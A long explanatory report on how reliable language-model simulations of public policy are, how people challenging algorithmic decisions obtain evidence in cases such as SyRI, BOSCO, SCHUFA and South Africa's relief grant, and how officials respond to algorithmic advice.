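In one reversed case, the system gave a vetoed licensing bill an 82% chance of adoption after the researchers moved it to a week after a catastrophic AI attack. The system was therefore not simply repeating memorized outcomes, though memorization may still have helped with the 48 real cases. A separate audit tested models with direct questions about six outcomes from 2023 or later. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered all six correctly, and an old version of GPT-3.5 answered four correctly, although its training data supposedly ended in September 2021.

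A clean test would use only bills that appeared after a model's training data ended. But most failures become official only when the legislature's term ends, so until then most bills with known outcomes are ones that passed. The largest usable set had 19 bills, of which 18 passed, so a program that always answered "pass" would have been right 95% of the time. Newer models are probably better at analysing a bill, but their training data also includes more outcomes. Le and colleagues have therefore saved 68 dated predictions to score after the current US Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

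They present the 48-decision test as an early version of their benchmark that has since been superseded. The newer tests include some simple baselines that are hard to beat. Predicting from the jurisdiction alone gave a balanced accuracy of 0.86 (the average of the accuracy on bills that passed and on those that failed). A language model that read a description of the bill scored 0.80, and adding the events that led up to the bill raised this to 0.89.

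Simulating the groups separately did not help either. A single request covering all the groups scored 0.77 out of 1 on predicting who would gain or lose. Separate agents scored 0.65, or 0.70 after three rounds of messages between them. Officials should not assume that a simulation in which agents argue with each other predicts better just because it looks more like politics.

### Weighing harm, cost and public preference

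Language models can also help search for policies. In *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026) looked for ways to reduce three harms from generative AI in the media: political manipulation, unemployment and sensationalism. Members of the public had suggested measures, such as requiring news publishers to disclose their use of AI. They suggested 31 for political manipulation alone, which can be combined in more than two billion ways.

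The simulation starts with short stories about the harm. A language model rewrites them as if a set of measures were in force, and a model then rates how severe the harm is and how many people it affects. The difference from the original stories is the estimated harm reduction. The research team rated the cost of each measure, and members of the public rated how much they wanted it. The program scores each combination as

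score = *α* × harm reduction − *β* × cost + *γ* × public support

A genetic algorithm searches for high-scoring combinations by keeping good ones, mixing them, making a few random changes and repeating. The weights *α*, *β* and *γ* strongly affect the advice.

| What the weights favour | Measures recommended, on average (range) | Fall in severity on a five-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| All three equally | 1 (1–2) | 1.28 |
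| Harm reduction and cost equally, public support ignored | 3 (2–4) | 1.67 |
| Harm reduction only | 11 (7–15) | 1.76 |

Because the weights are explicit, a critic can ask why a ministry chose them. The formula also contains a choice that the weights don't show, which is to add up the costs of the recommended measures but average their public support. Disclosure by news publishers has a cost of 1 and a support score of 19.74 out of 21. Teaching digital literacy in schools costs 3 and scores 18.04. Recommending both instead of disclosure alone raises the cost to 4 and lowers average support to 18.89, even though the public likes both ideas. Barnett and colleagues used the average so that the program would not recommend everything, but it probably helps explain why equal weights produce such short lists. Testing this would require changing the formula.

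The harm ratings come from a model that the researchers had aligned with human judgements. On 18 stories that 109 people helped to rate, its scores correlated with theirs at 0.79 for severity and 0.71 for the number of people affected, where 1 would be perfect. This is fairly good evidence that the model can judge how harmful a story seems to people, but not that the measures would work, because the same kind of model also wrote the story in which they worked.

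Repeated runs often gave different advice, and two thirds of recommended combinations were unique. Each run cost 60 to 180 dollars and took a couple of days, which limits how often a small organisation could repeat it. Barnett and colleagues have not yet tried the method with policymakers and offer it as a starting point for deliberation.

### Why the same prompt can give different answers

A language model calculates a probability for each next word or part of a word, and the software normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how much the choice varies. At temperature 0, the software always takes the most probable option, so identical prompts should give identical answers. But in the smallest test by Le and colleagues, a fifth of the predictions changed when they repeated identical requests to hosted models at temperature 0.

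Rounding is one reason a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of a calculation can affect the result. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it usually gets 0, but if it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. A supplier's servers process many customers' requests together, and the number of requests can change the order of the additions. When two words are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one the model writes, and the rest of the answer may then differ too.

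Engineers can make a language model give the same answer each time it runs the same prompt. In 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent one prompt to a model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. After its engineers made the order of calculation independent of the number of requests processed together, all 1,000 answers were the same, though the model ran more slowly. A ministry that runs a model on its own computers can use this method. A ministry that uses a supplier's service usually can't, so it should run each case many times and publish the distribution of answers.

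Ordinary code around the model can cause the same problem. An early program for preparing GPS-Bench's data broke ties in an order that changed between runs, which changed some of the answers marked as correct without warning. The researchers replaced the changing order with a fixed rule.

### When a supplier withdraws a model

AI companies regularly retire old models. In March 2023, OpenAI gave three days' notice that it would withdraw Codex, a code-writing model used in about a hundred research papers. After researchers objected, OpenAI kept the model available to them.

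If this happened to the model behind a ministry's simulated households, the ministry could still show its saved prompts and answers, and outsiders could check any totals calculated from them. But nobody could test how those households would respond to a payment of 550 euros. If a newer model gave a different answer, nobody could tell whether the payment or the change of model had caused the difference.

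The safest solution is a model whose trained parameters are public, so that the ministry and its critics can each keep a copy. Le and colleagues trained one with 7.7 billion parameters, which would need about 15 gigabytes of storage at two bytes each. They recorded the training settings, software versions and hardware, and the largest training run took about 15 minutes on one consumer graphics card. Training raised the model's score on who gains and who loses from 0.60 to 0.72. If a ministry needs a more capable private model, its contract could require the supplier to keep that version available to an independent auditor until the deadline for legal challenges has passed.

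### Three preconditions for use in policy

*We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (Luo, Arora and Guirado, 2026) argues that governments should meet three conditions before they rely on populations simulated with language models.

| Precondition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Do not treat simulations of marginalised populations as neutral technical outputs | Checks against what communities report about their own lives as well as past data, and a statement of what the model cannot capture |
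| Do not simulate populations without their participation | A say in the scenarios, assumptions and outcomes before anyone builds the model, then plain-language results and a formal chance to contest how officials interpret them |
| Do not simulate without accountability | An official record of who made each important choice, validation that the commissioning body does not control, and a route for affected people to challenge the simulation |

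The first condition addresses a weakness in historical data. If a benefits office used to turn migrants away, a simulation based on its records would predict that few migrants claim the heating subsidy, and the ministry might conclude that migrants do not need it. Once officials have used the result, later modellers may treat it as an established baseline.

Luo and colleagues also want developers to publish "simulation development and deployment reports". These would explain who built the simulation, whom they consulted, how they validated it and why that was sufficient, who should interpret the results, and how officials have used it so far, including failures. Reward Reports and the ODD protocol already cover much of the design. The record of past uses would especially help a challenger, who could check whether the same simulation had misled another ministry.

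The second condition goes too far in treating any divergence between the model and a community's own reports as a failure of the model. Tenants may believe that hardly any of their neighbours claim the subsidy when payment records show that half of them do. A disagreement is a good reason to investigate, but it does not establish whether the model or the reports are wrong.

Openness also conflicts with safety. Luo and colleagues warn that a government could use an accurate simulation of immigrants to plan more effective deportations. Publishing the model so that critics can replay it would give anyone the same ability. The conditions let communities contest a simulation but do not explicitly let them stop it. The conditions are also voluntary, although Luo and colleagues expect voluntary rules to have more effect while the field is small.

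### Policies that nobody has tried

Validation is difficult even for a developer who accepts all three conditions. As Luo and colleagues point out, nobody can compare a simulation's prediction with the outcome of a policy that was never implemented.

Modellers can test the simulation on a similar policy change. If the heating subsidy once rose from 400 to 500 euros, they can check whether the simulated households reproduce the change in claims, provided the language model's training data did not describe that change. A trial in two towns could test the response to 600 euros. Neither test would reveal much about replacing the subsidy with free insulation. The less a proposal resembles anything a government has tried, the less such tests can support the simulation's predictions about it, and the ministry should say so in the simulation report.

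As with the programming error in the subsidy model, replaying a simulation does not remove a bias that every run shares. Suppose 65% of real households would claim the new payment, but 80% of simulated households claim it because the language model makes them more diligent with forms than real ones. If single runs typically vary by three percentage points, the average of 100 runs will vary by only 0.3 points, so it will look precise but still be 15 points too high.

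Changing the instructions can expose some biases. In one GPS-Bench simulation of American restrictions on chip exports, agents formed 77 coalitions, none with both American and Chinese members. When the researchers told the agents to include a rival, 37 of 72 coalitions had both. Someone who only reran the first version might have concluded that the two sides could not cooperate.

Trying a second language model also helps check for errors peculiar to one company's model. Barnett and colleagues found that two Claude models gave lower harm ratings than their main model but similar estimates of how much the measures reduced harm, which makes such an error less likely in those estimates. Agreement between models is still limited evidence, because they have probably learned from much of the same text and could share a mistaken view of how people react to a policy. Surveying a few hundred real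 tenants would test the 80% figure better than simulating another thousand.

### Finding objections early

These simulations are easier to justify when officials use them to look for problems rather than to estimate totals. Luo and colleagues give the example of simulating the crowd at a large event to find weak points in an evacuation plan. Such a simulation does not have to be accurate overall, because people can check each problem it finds.

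The AI Economist gives an example of a tax loophole that anyone can confirm by hand, whether or not the simulated workers resemble real ones. Its workers learned to avoid tax by alternating between periods of high and low income. Suppose the rate is 40% on the first 100 coins in each period and 20% on anything above that. A worker who earns 100 coins in each of two periods pays 80 in total, while one who earns nothing and then 200 pays only 60.

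Simulated tenants could similarly complain that the heating payment would arrive after the winter bills were due, and an official could check the dates in a few minutes. False alarms would be common but quick to rule out. When Le and colleagues gave a model neutral summaries of 57 cases, its output included 94% of the types of actor involved, but about 40% of the types in that output were not on the researchers' list.

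It is riskier to treat a lack of simulated objections as evidence that nobody would object. In another GPS-Bench test, a model was asked to name the groups that four policies would affect, and it named 19 of the 30 that the researchers expected. It reliably named the most directly affected groups but more often missed those affected less directly, such as the landlords and energy suppliers who deal with unpaid bills in the case of a heating subsidy. The ministry would need an open consultation to hear from these indirectly affected groups.

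## Getting evidence in courts and appeals

People who think they were treated wrongly because of an algorithm eventually have to convince a judge or an appeal body, but most of the evidence, including the decision log and the model, belongs to the agency they are challenging. Courts in Europe and South Africa have recently dealt with this problem in several ways, and some challengers have won without seeing the model.

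### A survey of 168 disputes

Stewart, who lists missing evidence among five failure points, collected 168 disputes from 2012 to 2025 in which an algorithm had contributed to a harmful decision. The disputes concern jobs, housing, health care, policing, public benefits, credit and online platforms. For the 120 that had ended, Stewart compared the result with how much evidence the challengers had obtained, counting a settlement of at least $50,000 as a win.

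| Evidence the challengers had | Won | Lost | Share won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full: input data, outputs, and either the system's logic or comparable cases | 45 | 6 | 88% |
| Partial: outputs, or patterns in them | 56 | 2 | 97% |
| None | 1 | 10 | 9% |

Challengers won 101 of the 109 cases in which they had some access to evidence, and 1 of the 11 in which they had none. All six losses with full access were claims against online platforms. Stewart attributes these losses to a US law that shields platforms from liability for what users post. The quality of the explanation people had received made almost no difference. Among challengers with evidence, 94% won whether they had received a detailed explanation or none. All four who had a detailed explanation but no evidence lost.

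The gap is very large, but part of it comes from how Stewart measured access. In borderline cases, Stewart recorded partial access if the challengers could make a specific, testable claim, such as that a system penalises applicants over 50, and no access if their claims stayed general. Challengers who can make a specific claim already have a better case, so the grade partly measures the strength of their case.

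Lawyers also tend to turn down cases they cannot prove, and judges may order disclosure more readily when a claim already looks strong. Money matters too, since government agencies had evidence in all 34 of the resolved cases they brought, while 9 of the 32 challengers with private lawyers or no lawyer had no evidence. Stewart acknowledges these selection effects and does not argue that access to evidence causes success.

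Stewart graded every case alone. Two weeks later, Stewart regraded 50 of them and gave 47 the same access grade, which shows that Stewart was consistent but not that anyone else would agree. The case list in the paper's appendix also adds up to slightly different totals, with 94 wins out of 101 cases with access and 1 out of 14 without. It lists three of the lost cases as having no access, although the main text says they were lost despite having access.

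The survey is least informative about government. Most of its cases concern private companies, and only 30 concern public benefits and similar government decisions. Among those 30, all 20 resolved cases with access count as wins, but only three cases without access had been resolved. One of those three was a win, California's reversal of its unemployment lockouts, which came from political pressure. The 20 wins also include England's exam grades, which ministers dropped after protests, not because of evidence in court.

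### Testing a decision with altered inputs

Few people can afford to sue for access to a model, so Stewart proposes a cheaper way to get evidence. Anyone turned down with the help of an algorithm would have 30 days to request access to a test version of the system. They could change details of their own application and see whether the result changed, without seeing the code or the training data. Organisations sometimes tell an applicant that a higher income would have led to approval, but under Stewart's proposal the applicant would choose which details to change.

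Stewart's invented example is Maria, a 58-year-old engineer who scores 0.42 on a hiring test that requires 0.60.

| Change to Maria's application | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.42 |
| Graduation in 2011 instead of 1991 | 0.71 |
| "Michael Gordon" instead of "Maria Gonzalez" | 0.58 |
| Newer programming tools instead of older ones | 0.69 |

Maria would have got through with the changed graduation year. That does not prove discrimination, but it gives her grounds for an appeal in which the employer has to justify the difference. The last row shows why the employer needs a chance to answer. Stewart treats the change in terms as updated terminology, but an employer could reasonably reply that the newer tools are different skills.

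The same test would help with the heating subsidy. The household that the ministry refused because of an income of 24,600 euros could enter the corrected 23,800 and get the result "eligible", which would prove that the tax office's mistake had caused the refusal. The ministry would have to run the version of the program that it used for the original decision. If it had not kept that version, the appeal body would presume in the household's favour.

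A test that changes one detail at a time can mislead, because details of a person's life are connected. Changing only the graduation year makes Maria's application describe someone who left university in 2011 and has 25 years' experience. The model may not have been trained on any such combination, so its score may mean little. A test can also miss discrimination, because changing the name leaves the address and career history, which may still affect the score.

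Agencies worry that people would use the tests to learn how to cheat. Stewart would limit each person to 50 tests per decision and estimates that these would cover less than 1% of the possibilities in a model with 10 to 50 inputs. This is reassuring only for complicated models. Because each test can halve the remaining range, 15 tests are enough to find a secret income limit between 0 and 32,767 euros to the nearest euro. Benefit rules should be public anyway, but people would soon work out the thresholds in a fraud model that has only a few simple ones.

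A hundred applicants could also pool their tests, and the combined 5,000 might be enough to build a rough copy of the model, a practice known as model extraction. For fraud detection, Stewart would therefore let only licensed representatives run the tests. Organisations can also cheat by programming the test version to behave better than the real one, much as carmakers did with emissions tests. Regulators would have to run unannounced tests to check for this.

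Stewart points to a precedent in American housing, where people have tested landlords since 1968 with pairs of applications that differ only in a trait such as race. The feared gaming did not happen. But trained testers working for civil rights groups do most of this testing, which suggests that many benefit claimants would need similar help.

### What European law lets people see

EU law gives people several ways to ask how a decision was made, but no right to run such tests. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to benefit offices as well as banks.

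| Route | What a person can obtain | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | Their own data and, for automated decisions, "meaningful information about the logic involved" | National law can restrict it, for example to protect social security |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Protection against fully automated decisions with serious effects; where a contract or consent allows them, human review and a chance to contest | Does not apply if a human really makes the decision |
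| AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation of the AI system's role and of the main elements of the decision | Covers only certain high-risk uses |
| Freedom of information | Documents and sometimes code, even for people whom the system does not affect | Exemptions for security, intellectual property and other interests |

Governments usually automate decisions under a specific law. Article 22 of the GDPR requires that law to contain suitable safeguards, so what a claimant can demand depends on how well the legislature wrote them.

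The word "solely" in Article 22 once seemed to let an organisation avoid the rule by having a person sign off on the computer's result. The Court of Justice of the European Union made this harder in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau that calculates scores banks use to decide whom to lend to. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the bank draws strongly on it. The same reasoning could cover a fraud score that one agency calculates and another almost always follows. Stewart notes that the ruling did not address whether people may test the system.

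In February 2025, the court decided what counts as meaningful information. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused someone a contract worth 10 euros a month after an automated credit check by the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that the customer could demand an intelligible account of how the bureau had used their data to reach the result. A complicated formula would not meet this requirement, but telling the customer how far different data would have changed the result might. This comes close to Stewart's proposal, except that the bureau still chooses the variations.

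The Dun & Bradstreet ruling also requires a company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret to show the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court. The authority or court, not the company, then weighs the two sides' interests and decides the question.

Four Germans who wanted SCHUFA to explain their credit scores are still waiting, even though Germany's Federal Court of Justice has ruled in their favour on the principle. *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026) describes the court's rulings of 21 October 2026. If a score really decided whether a bank or shop would deal with someone, SCHUFA must explain how it rated each type of data and how it weighed those ratings against each other. It cannot refuse merely by calling the method a business secret. The court also criticised six regional appeal courts for demanding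 too much proof from consumers.

SCHUFA nevertheless won all four appeals. The regional court in Dresden must now hear the cases again and establish whether each score was decisive. The claimants must rewrite two parts of their requests that the judges found too vague. The judges also doubted that the right covers the "base score", which SCHUFA calculates only for consumers themselves. So people may have to show that a score mattered before they can find out how it worked. For public benefits, a decision log that recorded what the official saw would make a score's influence much easier to show.

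Article 86 of the AI Act covers some decisions that the GDPR does not, because it applies even when an official makes the decision, as long as the decision is based on the AI system's output. Like the Act's logging duties, it covers decisions about essential public benefits, but claimants will probably get little from it before those duties start in December 2027. It gives them a right to an explanation, but no right to inspect or test anything.

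These three rights apply only to decisions about a particular person, so they can't be used to contest a policy recommendation. Someone who objects to a general rule or a whole system has to use freedom of information law or challenge the legislation behind it.

### SyRI and the model that judges never saw

Dutch campaigners went to court to challenge the legislation behind SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie), a system the government used to look for benefit and tax fraud. At the request of municipalities and other public bodies, the social affairs minister could link 17 categories of data about people, such as their work, taxes and housing. A risk model then flagged those who seemed worth investigating. The resulting report could stay in a register for two years. The government had to announce each project in its official gazette, but it did not have to tell the people who had been flagged.

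Those people seldom knew, so they had little chance to object. Several civil-society groups and two individuals sued the state, and a trade union federation joined them. Meuwese (2020), in *Regulating algorithmic decision-making one case at the time*, explains that there was no administrative decision to challenge in an administrative court, so the groups took a risk and went to a civil court.

The groups described SyRI as a dragnet that used self-learning software, while the state said it compared existing facts using a simple decision tree. The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) records that the judges could not tell who was right, because the state had withheld the risk model and its indicators even from them. The state defended this secrecy by arguing that people would change their behaviour if they knew what the model looked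 for. The judges accepted for the purposes of the case that SyRI was not using deep learning at the time, but noted that the law would have allowed it.

The government lost because it kept the model secret. Under the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights, a state must justify intruding on people's privacy. Without the model, the court could not check whether the intrusion was proportionate or whether anyone had dealt with the risk of bias against poor neighbourhoods. It held that SyRI was not transparent or verifiable enough, and that the legislation had no binding effect. The University of Antwerp uses the judgment's phrase "transparency in the interest of verifiability" to summarise the principle.

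Stewart's survey records SyRI as a win with full access to evidence, but according to the judgment the challengers did not have full access. With that corrected, challengers would have won two of the four resolved government cases without access. In a 2016 Wisconsin case, by contrast, Eric Loomis could not examine the risk score a judge had considered when sentencing him, and the state's supreme court still upheld its use. Loomis had to prove that something was wrong, whereas in the SyRI case in The Hague the government had to prove that its system was acceptable.

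Despite the victory, the court declined to order the state to disclose the risk models or destroy the data it had collected, according to ESCR-Net, a human rights network. Someone SyRI had flagged in 2018 still could not find out why. The government did not appeal, but it had little to lose by accepting the ruling. Meuwese notes that only a handful of municipalities were using SyRI, that no new requests had come in for a while, and that a newspaper investigation had reported that the system had not found a single case of fraud. The judges did not say what a lawful system would need, and the responsible minister hinted at a replacement.

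### BOSCO and the seven-year request for code

In 2018 Civio, a Spanish foundation that campaigns for open government, requested the source code of BOSCO, a program that checks whether households qualify for a discount on their electricity bills. Errors in the program's configuration had affected thousands of vulnerable people. Spain's Transparency Council, which rules on such requests, did not grant Civio the code, and neither did the lower courts.

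The government's strongest argument was security. Civio's *The Spanish National Court again rejects opening the source code* (2024) describes a report by a ministry IT official, which the judges accepted. The official said that someone with the code could use the ministry's computers to mine cryptocurrency, imitate the ministry in fraudulent emails and get into the tax and social security databases that BOSCO consults. Civio replied that the ministry's logo was already on all its websites, and that the code should not contain passwords for any database.

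Attackers can find weaknesses in source code, such as unchecked inputs, but a ministry can fix these or remove the sensitive parts before it publishes the rest. The foundation Civio argued in *Transparency of public-sector algorithms at stake* (2025) that Spanish law required partial release wherever possible, and that the government had never explained why it could not provide a partial version.

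The Supreme Court ruled for Civio on 11 September 2025. Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025) weighs the competing interests and concludes that the government should provide the code. According to Civio (2025), the judges treated access to public information as a constitutional right that neither national security nor intellectual property could limit absolutely. Other agencies can still raise either objection, but they will have to show what harm a particular release would do.

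BOSCO's source code is unusually good evidence because the program applies written rules. A programmer can compare each condition in the code with the regulation and see whether the program leaves out a group that the law includes. A programmer would learn much less from the code of a model trained on data. Even BOSCO's code doesn't contain the income figure that the tax office sent about a particular household, so a household that was refused would still need the record of its own case.

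The ruling also came late, and complying with it took even longer. Civio reported that it still did not have the code at the end of 2025. *Hidden automated decisions for social services* (Vink, 2026) reports that Civio was preparing new requests that cite the judgment, including some about algorithms in social security and the public employment service.

### South Africa's relief grant

South Africa's best-known case concerned the Social Relief of Distress grant and had little to do with code. The grant pays 370 rand (about 23 US dollars) a month to adults with almost no income. The April 2022 rules required everyone to apply online. Software checked applicants' bank accounts and government databases for signs of income, and if the two disagreed, the bank check prevailed. The legal scholar Gaffley points out that the system could count any deposit as income, including a loan or money held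 for someone else.

Applicants could appeal but could not submit anything new, so someone with proof that a deposit was a loan could not use it. The High Court of South Africa's *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025) records that the government conceded this point in court.

The think tank Institute for Economic Justice and the grassroots movement #PayTheGrants challenged the regulations. They could build much of their case without access to the software, because the rules were public and the institute had sworn statements from 79 grant applicants. The government's own figures also provided useful evidence.

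| | March 2022 | April 2022, under the new rules |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | Over 15.8 million | Just over 8.1 million |
| Approvals | 10.9 million | 5.6 million |
| Approvals as a share of applications | 69% | 69% |

The number of approvals almost halved, but the share of applications that succeeded did not change, so fewer people were applying. A log of refusals would not have shown this. These figures don't show how much of the fall in applications was due to the online form, because the same rules also lowered the income limit from 595 to 350 rand a month.

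In January 2025 the High Court found the online-only applications and the bank and database checks unlawful. The judge also required the government to let people submit new evidence when they appealed, according to the law firm Fasken (2025). Daily Maverick's *SRD grant system design has 'ulterior purpose' to exclude people* (2026) reports that he concluded the government had kept within its budget by using procedural barriers to stop eligible people from getting the grant. Proving this took a challenge to the design of the whole system, because an applicant appealing against a single refusal could hardly have done so.

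The government appealed, which suspended the order. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026 (Roberts, 2026). The government warned that the High Court's order could cost up to 139 billion rand a year. allAfrica's *Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant* reports that the judges asked whether the online system shut out people without phones or digital skills, and then reserved judgment. The checks continue in the meantime, and Daily Maverick (2026) reports that Open Secrets, a South African non-profit, obtained documents showing that the government has contracted six banks to run means tests until July 2027.

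GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant* reports the government's practical objection that replacing automation with human checks for about 15 million people would cause "administrative paralysis". The objection is serious because the government repeats the checks every month, and ten minutes per person would take 2.5 million hours each time. But accepting new evidence on appeal would require human review only of disputed results. The government's lawyer also admitted that outdated databases could wrongly exclude people, and said those people could appeal to have their information corrected. This seems to conflict with the government's earlier concession that an appeal allows no new evidence.

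### What people say they need

Lawyers and researchers designed most of these routes with little information about what affected people would do with them. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (*Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, 2025) interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes to visitors. Each read a fictional letter from their city warning that they had let their home illegally and could face a penalty of up to 21,750 euros. The letter mentioned an AI system, based on one that Amsterdam had planned but not put into use.

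The participants then saw the kind of explanation software often produces, a list of factors with numbers attached. The street code had added 3.87 to the risk and an anonymous tip had added 2.5. They found this of little use. "Don't give me these numbers," one said. They all wanted to know first why the city thought they had broken the rules. Many also wanted to see the rule itself to check whether they had broken it.

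Participants' questions about the system depended on their situation and on what they knew. Someone with a valid permit could just show it. Some participants began to question the algorithm when they imagined having to prove that they had never rented out their home. Most of those who knew little about AI did not want to know how the system worked, because they could not see how they would use the information. Only people with experience of AI fairness wanted details such as the weight of each factor or how the developers had built the model.

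Many wanted help from an independent person with legal and technical knowledge who could question the city on their behalf. They generally thought challenging the algorithm itself would be more feasible for a group, since people with similar cases could look for repeated errors. They agreed that correcting the AI's mistakes should not be their job, and a few wanted compensation for the time it took.

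The letter was imaginary, and the participants owned or rented homes they could let to tourists. Many had studied subjects such as engineering, computer science or law. People living on benefits are likely to have less time and money for a dispute, so they may need even more help. The interviews suggest that a full technical disclosure would not help most people unless someone else could read it for them.

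### Who should look inside a secret model

Letting an independent expert examine a model could also resolve many of the objections to disclosure, because showing the model to one trustworthy person is much less risky than publishing it. How much secrecy an agency needs depends on what it is protecting.

Trade secrecy is the strongest objection to disclosure when a private company sells the model and competitors could copy it. It is weak in cases like BOSCO, where the government wrote its own eligibility program and has no competitors. Before signing a contract to buy a model, an agency can require the supplier to allow inspections. The fear that people will game the system is a weak objection when the program applies a public rule, but a more convincing one for a fraud model. Even so, The Hague's judges were not persuaded that the state had to hide SyRI's risk model completely, according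 to Human Rights Watch (2020).

Stewart describes several forms of what lawyers might call mediated access, in which someone other than the claimant examines the system.

| Who examines the system | What the claimant receives | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A licensed representative | A summary of the findings that bear on the case | The claimant has to trust someone else's reading |
| A regulator that runs its own tests | Error rates for different groups | These may not explain an individual decision |
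| A neutral third party who reports to a judge | Confirmation that the system works as the agency describes | The claimant cannot respond to details they have not seen |
| The claimant, after a delay | Direct access once the information is less useful for cheating | An appeal deadline may already have passed |

The third arrangement would have suited SyRI. An expert could have told the judges within days whether it was a simple decision tree, without revealing anything publicly that would help a fraudster. Courts can get this kind of technical help, as Dutch judges did from independent advisers in the AERIUS dispute. If an agency refuses even a confidential inspection, judges have good reason to count the lack of proof against it, as the court in The Hague did.

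An expert who inspects a system confidentially may still miss facts that only the claimant knows, such as that a deposit was a loan. The expert should therefore be allowed to give the claimant their own data and the rule the system applied to them, even if the rest of the model stays secret.

These arrangements also require a judge or regulator to appoint someone. Most people who dispute a small benefit will get no further than an appeal to the agency, where a sealed model and a team of experts would cost more than the benefit is worth. Often they would only need to see the data behind the refusal and be allowed to send in a document that proves it wrong.

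## Whether official review corrects decisions and systems

A household that finds a mistake in its file still needs an official who will read the correction and can change the result. Many governments promise that an official will review an algorithm's output before it takes effect or reconsider it afterwards. How well this works depends on how officials handle individual cases and whether anyone then fixes the same fault for everyone else.

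### British decisions that an official signs

In the UK, people have more specific rights against a decision if no official took a real part in it. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* rewrote the rules on automated decisions in the UK GDPR, the British version of the EU's privacy law. Article 22C, in force since 5 February 2026, applies when an organisation uses personal data to take a significant decision solely by automated means. The organisation must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

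The same Act made automated decisions easier to introduce. Public Law Project warned in its *Written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill Public Bill Committee* that the bill would remove people's existing right not to have computers make significant decisions about them without meaningful human involvement. People would keep that right only for decisions using especially sensitive data, such as health records.

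None of the four safeguards applies if there was "meaningful human involvement" in the decision. The Act does not define this phrase, but anyone applying it must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. A minister can also specify, with Parliament's approval, which cases count. LOTI and Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026) explains that human review is therefore a compliance task and also determines whether a decision counts as solely automated. An agency can avoid Article 22C by adding an official to the end of the process, as long as the official's involvement is meaningful.

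The UK's information regulator, the ICO, consulted on draft guidance about automated decisions between March and May 2026. According to the law firm Stevens & Bolton, the draft requires an official reviewing a decision to have real authority, understand the basis of the output and be able to override it. The ICO's draft impact assessment mentions evidence that organisations have been inconsistent about this. Parliament set a looser test for the intelligence services. Their decisions do not count as "entirely automated" if the process gives a human the opportunity to accept, reject or influence them, so a "confirm" button would probably be enough.

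In the heating example, an official confirmed the decision to refuse the household after 20 seconds. If British law applied, the ministry owed the household all four safeguards unless those 20 seconds counted as meaningful involvement, in which case the household could rely only on its ordinary right of appeal and the general duties of public authorities. The household needs evidence of how the official worked to establish whether the involvement was meaningful, and the ministry's decision log may be the only source.

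One of those general duties is that a minister must ask the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. Lord Diplock set it out in a 1976 case about schools in the House of Lords, then the highest court. The education secretary had ordered Tameside council to go ahead with a plan for comprehensive schools, because he doubted that the council could select pupils for its grammar schools in time without the teachers' cooperation. He had not found out whether it could manage without them, and the Lords ruled against him.

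In *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, Huq (2026) argues that this duty covers decisions in which AI materially influences an official. The authority would have to inquire into the facts of the case, the system's suitability for the task and its reliability. The more officials rely on the output, the more they would need to know.

The courts require little investigation from public authorities. In a case about the reburial of Richard III, judges held that an authority mainly decides for itself what to investigate, and that a court intervenes only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information. The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that this standard is strict enough for AI and suggests closer scrutiny where fundamental rights are at risk. Huq thinks the existing standard is adequate, because once an official depends on a system, facts about its reliability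 become central to a rational decision. Under either view, the claimant has to go to court and prove the failure, whereas Article 22C obliges the organisation to offer a way to contest the decision from the start.

### How people respond to an algorithm's advice

Both legal tests assume that an official can improve on a machine's recommendation. Officials might instead follow it too readily, which psychologists call automation bias, or follow it only when it suits their own views.

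In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Participants each chose 12 times between two applicants for a job or a loan, and earned more if the applicant they chose performed well. About a third had no AI, another third had advice from a "generic" model that used gender and nationality, and the rest had advice from a "fair" model that ignored both. The researchers told participants which model they had and warned that relying on the generic one might lead them to discriminate.

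Participants were no more likely to follow the fair model than the generic, discriminatory one, and they did not follow either very closely. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following its advice. The advice still changed their choices. Without AI, participants tended to favour women. With the fair model this preference disappeared, and with the generic model they discriminated against women and Italians.

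These professionals were playing for a few euros and were not public officials. Gaudeul and colleagues cite some earlier experiments that are closer to government. In the Netherlands, researchers showed people a prediction about teachers' performance that conflicted with other evidence, and said it came from either an algorithm or a human expert. Participants did not trust the algorithm more than the expert. In one round, they were more willing to accept a poor prediction about a teacher from a negatively stereotyped minority, whichever source it was attributed to. A later round with 1,345 civil servants did not repeat that result, perhaps because a scandal over discriminatory checks on childcare benefits had just made Dutch officials more careful.

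*'Just like I thought'* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) found a similar selectiveness among Dutch police officers using a mock crime-prediction system. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition, and adding an explanation did not affect their trust. Such officers are unlikely to catch a faulty recommendation that fits their prejudices, though they may well catch one that seems odd to them.

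Albright, an economist, compared real American bail decisions in which judges did and did not receive an algorithm's recommendation. In marginal cases, a lenient recommendation raised the number of lenient decisions by 30–40%. The results fit the idea that a recommendation lets judges share the blame if a released defendant commits a crime. If so, officials may follow an algorithm's recommendation without being persuaded by it.

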